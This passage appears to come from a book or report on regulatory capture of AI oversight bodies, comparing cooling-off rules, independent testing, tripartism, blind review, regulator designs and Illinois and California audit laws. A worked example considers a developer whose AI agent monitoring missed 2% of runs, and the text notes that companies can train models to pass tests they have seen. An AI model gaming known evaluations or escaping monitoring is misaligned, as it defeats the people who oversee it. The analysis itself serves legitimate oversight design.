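A legislature can protect an oversight body without deciding whether AI companies are sincere, but it needs to know what might bias the overseer's decisions. A rule aimed at money may do nothing about an outlook the overseer shares with the companies, and may make a shortage of experts worse. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter likewise want reformers to diagnose the cause of capture before choosing a remedy, and warn that research on prevention is at an early stage. Apart from the Gujarat trial of pollution audits, hardly anyone has tested a safeguard against capture by experiment, so the case for most of them rests on how well they fit the cause.

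### Rules about money and jobs

Gift bans, financial disclosure and cooling-off periods target officials' material interests. A cooling-off period bars an official from working for a regulated company for some time after she leaves office. In Tirole's model of collusion, this makes the company's favours worth less to her. It should help most where officials favour a particular future employer, as the patent examiners did.

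None of these rules changes a sincere opinion, such as the regulator's trust in the company's 0.5% estimate. Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers advise other people on the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if those people guessed high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who didn't have to, and their listeners didn't discount it enough. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, but an official who has declared a conflict may also feel less need to guard against it.

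Cooling-off periods also make experts more expensive to hire. Suppose an AI company would pay an engineer $600,000 a year and an agency can pay her $200,000. Three years of public service then cost her $1.2 million in lost pay. If the law keeps her out of the industry for two more years, and she earns $200,000 a year elsewhere, the cost rises to $2 million. The rule reduces one cause of capture, but it will also deter some recruits and make the agency rely more on the companies' own staff and tests, which is another cause of capture.

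The agency could pay her the difference during those two years, which would cost it $800,000. A cheaper rule would keep her off any case involving a company she had recently worked for or was talking to about a job. This might remove much of the favouritism while letting the agency keep her skills. It works less well in an industry with only four or five leading companies, because each recusal takes away a large part of her work.

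### Reducing what the overseer needs

An evaluator who fears losing access to a company has a reason to keep quiet about minor but embarrassing findings. A legal right of access removes that reason, because the company can no longer expel her. Where no such law exists, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a company make a single multi-year commitment to provide both money and access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

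The overseer needs its own computers and its own tests as well as access, because a company can comply with an access requirement by handing over millions of records that nobody has time to read. Tests that developers have never seen are especially useful, because a company cannot train its model to pass them. In the earlier example of 1,000 hazards, 82 got past both checks when the regulator reused the company's tests in 80% of cases. If the regulator could build enough of its own tests to cut reuse to 20%, 28 would get past both checks.

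Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, but would allow no industry money for writing standards. This is a sensible way to divide the costs, but if every evaluator uses the same software, a flaw in it will make them all miss the same hazards.

Agencies can buy computers more easily than they can hire expert staff. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared American agencies and found that those with their own scientific expertise, such as the Food and Drug Administration, were more independent than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. Expertise probably helped, but an agency with strong political support can also afford better scientists. McCarty recommends careers and training that don't depend on the regulated industry. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for public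 service, and conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a profession in its own right rather than a step toward a job at an AI company.

The industry can fund this if companies have no say over the money. A levy fixed by law leaves an agency much freer than fees like the Food and Drug Administration's, which it must renegotiate every five years with the companies that pay them.

An auditor's dependence on her client calls for a different change, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial. But random assignment requires enough qualified auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet that state's new requirements at first, because financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.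 If only three firms qualify and one of them is lenient, it will get about a third of the audits even if the draw is fair. An auditor could also hope to sell consulting work to the companies it audits, so the rules would have to restrict that too.

### Checking a sincere opinion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite noticed that trust and capture both depend on years of contact between the same people at an agency and a company, so rotating inspectors weakens both. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they proposed adding a third party instead, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental charity, would receive all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the company, and be able to take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator.

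Under this arrangement, if a company persuades an inspector to overlook a real danger, a group that has read the same file can still sue. If the inspector has overlooked only a harmless technicality, the group has little to gain from suing, so the inspector and the company can continue their useful co-operation. The proposal is well suited to cultural capture because nobody has to prove why the inspector was lenient.

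The group might also be captured, or be so zealous that it sues over trivial matters. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed opening the role to competition, so that another group could take it over. In AI, the files may also contain details that would help an attacker, so the group would need secure premises and technical staff as well as lawyers.

A government would also have to decide which group to admit. Daniel Schwarcz, whose research Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that consumer representatives do best when they share a focus and have legitimacy and expertise. Groups concerned with AI disagree about whether to worry most about jobs, privacy or loss of control. A group that fears the same disasters as the developers would check how well the developers prevent them, but might never ask about other harms.

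Agencies can also build disagreement into their own work. Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing independent "devil's advocates". Sincere dissenters are probably more useful than appointed ones. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than one playing devil's advocate.

Recording dissent protects people who disagree but lack the power to prevail, so it helps only in an agency where someone disagrees. An examiner's original finding would stay in the file beside the final version, her manager would have to explain any change in writing, and someone outside the chain of command would read both. With such a record, Carmen Segarra's superiors at the New York Fed could have overruled her finding on Goldman Sachs without asking her to change it.

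In a blind second review, another official judges the evidence before she sees the company's estimate or her colleague's conclusion. In Linda Babcock's experiment on lawsuits, people were less biased if they read the file before learning which side they were on, which supports this order. Hiding the company's name would be harder, because its products may be easy to recognise.

How well blind review works depends heavily on who the reviewers are. If 90% of an agency's staff trust the industry's risk estimates and it picks two reviewers at random, both will trust those estimates about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If half the staff trust them, the figure is about 25%. An agency that adds a second review without changing whom it hires may therefore find that the two reviewers nearly always agree, and take this as proof that the first reviewer was right.

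An outside body can help when everyone inside an agency agrees. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews major rules by comparing their costs with their benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also in Carpenter and Moss's book, argue that the office is hard to capture because it deals with many industries. They want it to also review decisions not to regulate, which would matter for cultural capture because officials who honestly see no danger often write no rule. Courts are less useful in such cases because, as Elizabeth Magill points out in the same book, judges usually have to wait until a rule exists and someone with the right to sue brings a case.

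### Appointing a sceptic

In Tai's formal model, the industry spends resources trying to win the regulator over, and only some of these efforts also produce useful information. The legislature does best with a regulator who is open to the informative efforts but starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is. A regulator who shares the legislature's aims and whom the industry cannot influence is therefore not always the best choice.

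A simpler example than Tai's shows the reasoning. Suppose a legislature wants banks to hold capital worth 10% of their assets. The banks can supply good data on what a rule would do, and a regulator who listens to them will come to want a figure two points lower.

| Regulator | What the banks do | Resulting rule | Distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 10%, open to persuasion | Supply data | 8% | 2 points |
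| Wants 10%, immune to persuasion | Supply nothing, since it would gain them nothing | 7% or 13%, because she lacks data | 3 points |
| Wants 12%, open to persuasion | Supply data | 10% | None |

The result depends on the banks' briefings containing real information. If they contain only flattery, the legislature gains nothing from a regulator who is open to them. The legislature must also know roughly how far the briefings will move her, because a sceptic who is never persuaded will set the rule two points too high.

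McCarty's model points the other way, because a firm holds back when the agency's aims differ from its own, whereas Tai's companies can win over a sceptic by producing information. For AI, the answer probably depends on whether a developer can refuse to admit a sceptical evaluator. If it can, it has no need to persuade her, so appointing sceptics makes more sense once the law gives them access.

### Three designs for an AI regulator

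Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that the alternative is "regulatory debt", a growing number of improvised uses of laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

An agency of this kind could have public money and legal powers from the start. Its wide remit might also protect it, because it would deal with cloud providers, app stores and data brokers as well as AI developers, and companies with opposed interests have reasons to challenge one another's claims. Staffing would be its weakest point. It would have to recruit many of its experts from the few companies that know how to build frontier models, and those experts might all arrive with the same view of which risks matter. Carrigan's finding that agencies with several tasks perform worse on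 average is another reason for caution.

Congress could instead divide the work among several agencies. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that this makes collusion harder, because each regulator knows less and the company has more people to win over. But Moss and Carpenter point out that if the problem is a lack of expertise, as in McCarty's account of finance, dividing the work could make it worse. An agency with thirty experts can build its own tests, but if those experts are split evenly among three agencies, each agency may have to rely on the company's tests.

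The second design is a self-regulator funded by the industry. Demis Hassabis proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies it would oversee. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

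The best feature of Demis Hassabis's proposed AI watchdog is that it could soon pay for world-class staff and large amounts of computing. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the proposal, but Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the watchdog among ideas under discussion.

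The body would be most vulnerable to capture in its first years. Most of its money would come from the industry, developers could decline to take part, and it would at first consult them on the tests. Hassabis wants it to build its own secret tests eventually, and to have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. But by then the companies would have helped decide what counts as a dangerous result, and new staff would learn the job from methods the companies had helped shape. The body might also co-ordinate a slowdown among developers, which would expose it to Sacks's charge of running a cartel.

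Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the arrangement before the 2008 crisis in which companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but critics still worry that the public governors' own conflicts of interest will shift over time. FINRA is also backed by a public regulator, the SEC, and enforces laws that Congress passed. An AI body created before such a regulator and laws exist would have neither. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but does not think they can replace public oversight. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help.

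The third design is competing private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make joining voluntary and protect companies that join from some lawsuits.

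Competition gives private regulators a reason to invent better tests, and they can pay market salaries. The state can also withdraw one regulator's licence without shutting down all oversight. But if companies can choose their regulator, as American savings banks once could, they may choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by watching results. That works for frequent harms such as fraud, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon stand out, but works badly for rare disasters, because a lenient regulator may pass many dangerous products before one fails.

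*Both eyes open*, the earlier paper on such markets, adds that paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies can fail. If good auditing makes companies behave, the auditors have nothing to catch and little reason to improve their methods.

### Who hires the auditor under current rules

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

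The EU AI Act does not require a comparable yearly outside audit. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate their own models, and the European Commission can then evaluate them too, for example when it is unclear from a company's documents whether the company has complied. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators, but the developer appoints them.

| | Illinois audit | European Commission evaluation |
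|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The Commission, which can do the work itself or appoint independent experts |
| Who pays? | The developer | The Commission |
| Who sees the report? | The developer sees all of it; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | No specific rule, so apparently the developer | The Commission |

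The Illinois auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, but the developer can make her read them on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though it must describe and justify what it removes. The audit section does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve.

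A ban on financial interests helps less than it seems to. The act does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Next year's audit fee also gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, even if neither owns a share in the other. The Gujarat factories' auditors misreported even under a three-year limit, which is stricter than anything in the Illinois rule.

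California has focused on who may audit AI. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), directs the state to designate "independent verification organizations" qualified to assess AI systems (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, that law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

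Together the two laws could increase the supply of competent auditors, which any system of random assignment would need. They seem to leave the company that wants the audit to choose and pay the auditor. State approval keeps out unqualified firms, but it cannot by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient approved firm. Much will depend on whether California withdraws approval from firms that miss serious problems.

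A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine parts of both approaches. As DLA Piper (2026) describes it, the federal government would license and oversee the verifiers, and large developers would hire them.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its terms on all four questions in the table last only as long as the companies keep to them.

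### One audit under two systems

In its published safety framework, a hypothetical developer promises to monitor every AI agent it uses for high-risk work, but a software error left 2% of those agents' runs unmonitored last year. The developer could be audited under either of two systems, and nobody takes a bribe in either. Under company choice, the developer picks and pays its auditor, as in Illinois. Under random assignment, a public body draws the auditor by lot and pays her a flat fee from a fund to which all large developers must contribute.

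Both systems let the developer write the main standard it is audited against. An Illinois audit tests whether the developer has met the act's requirements, and the act mainly requires it to write a safety framework and follow it. If this developer had defined "high-risk work" so narrowly that the unmonitored runs fell outside it, both auditors could honestly report that it had complied. Only a standard written by someone else would prevent this.

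When the developer chooses its own auditor, three firms bid and it takes the cheapest, which plans to check 50 randomly chosen runs. If 2% of all runs escaped the monitor, the auditor's chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. When the auditor is instead assigned at random for a flat fee, the fee pays for a sample of 200 runs, which raises the chance to about 98%. The developer may have wanted only to save money, but the cheapest bid still gives it a weaker check.

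An auditor who finds unmonitored runs must decide whether they amount to a "material deviation" or a trivial lapse. An auditor chosen by the company might expect to keep a contract worth $5 million a year for five more years. If a harsh finding makes her 20 percentage points more likely to lose that $25 million, it costs her $5 million on average. A randomly assigned auditor's future work doesn't depend on what she finds. If, for illustration, the chosen auditor reports such a problem as material 60% of the time and the assigned auditor 90%, the chance that the auditor finds the problem and reports it as material is about 38% (0.64 × 0.6) under company choice and 88% (0.98 × 0.9) under random assignment.

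Random assignment would not correct an opinion that both auditors share. If everyone in the field thinks short gaps in monitoring are harmless, the assigned auditor will probably think so too, and her 90% is too optimistic. A blind second reviewer from another field, such as aviation or banking, would be more likely to question that belief.

Under the Illinois rules, the developer receives the audit report and has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send a copy to the state. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. According to Latham & Watkins, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of a year's sales, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine. Choosing the auditor by lot doesn't change any of this. It would help more to have the auditor send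 the full report directly to the state, and to let the state order repairs and check that the company has made them.

A new auditor every year would spend much of her time learning how the company's systems work, and each change would give another firm access to the company's secrets. A state could instead assign each auditor by lot for three years, bar her from serving the same company again straight afterwards, and forbid anyone to dismiss her without the state's consent. She would have time to learn the systems and no prospect of immediate renewal. By the third year she might have grown fond of the people she audits, so a separate team should repeat some of her tests.
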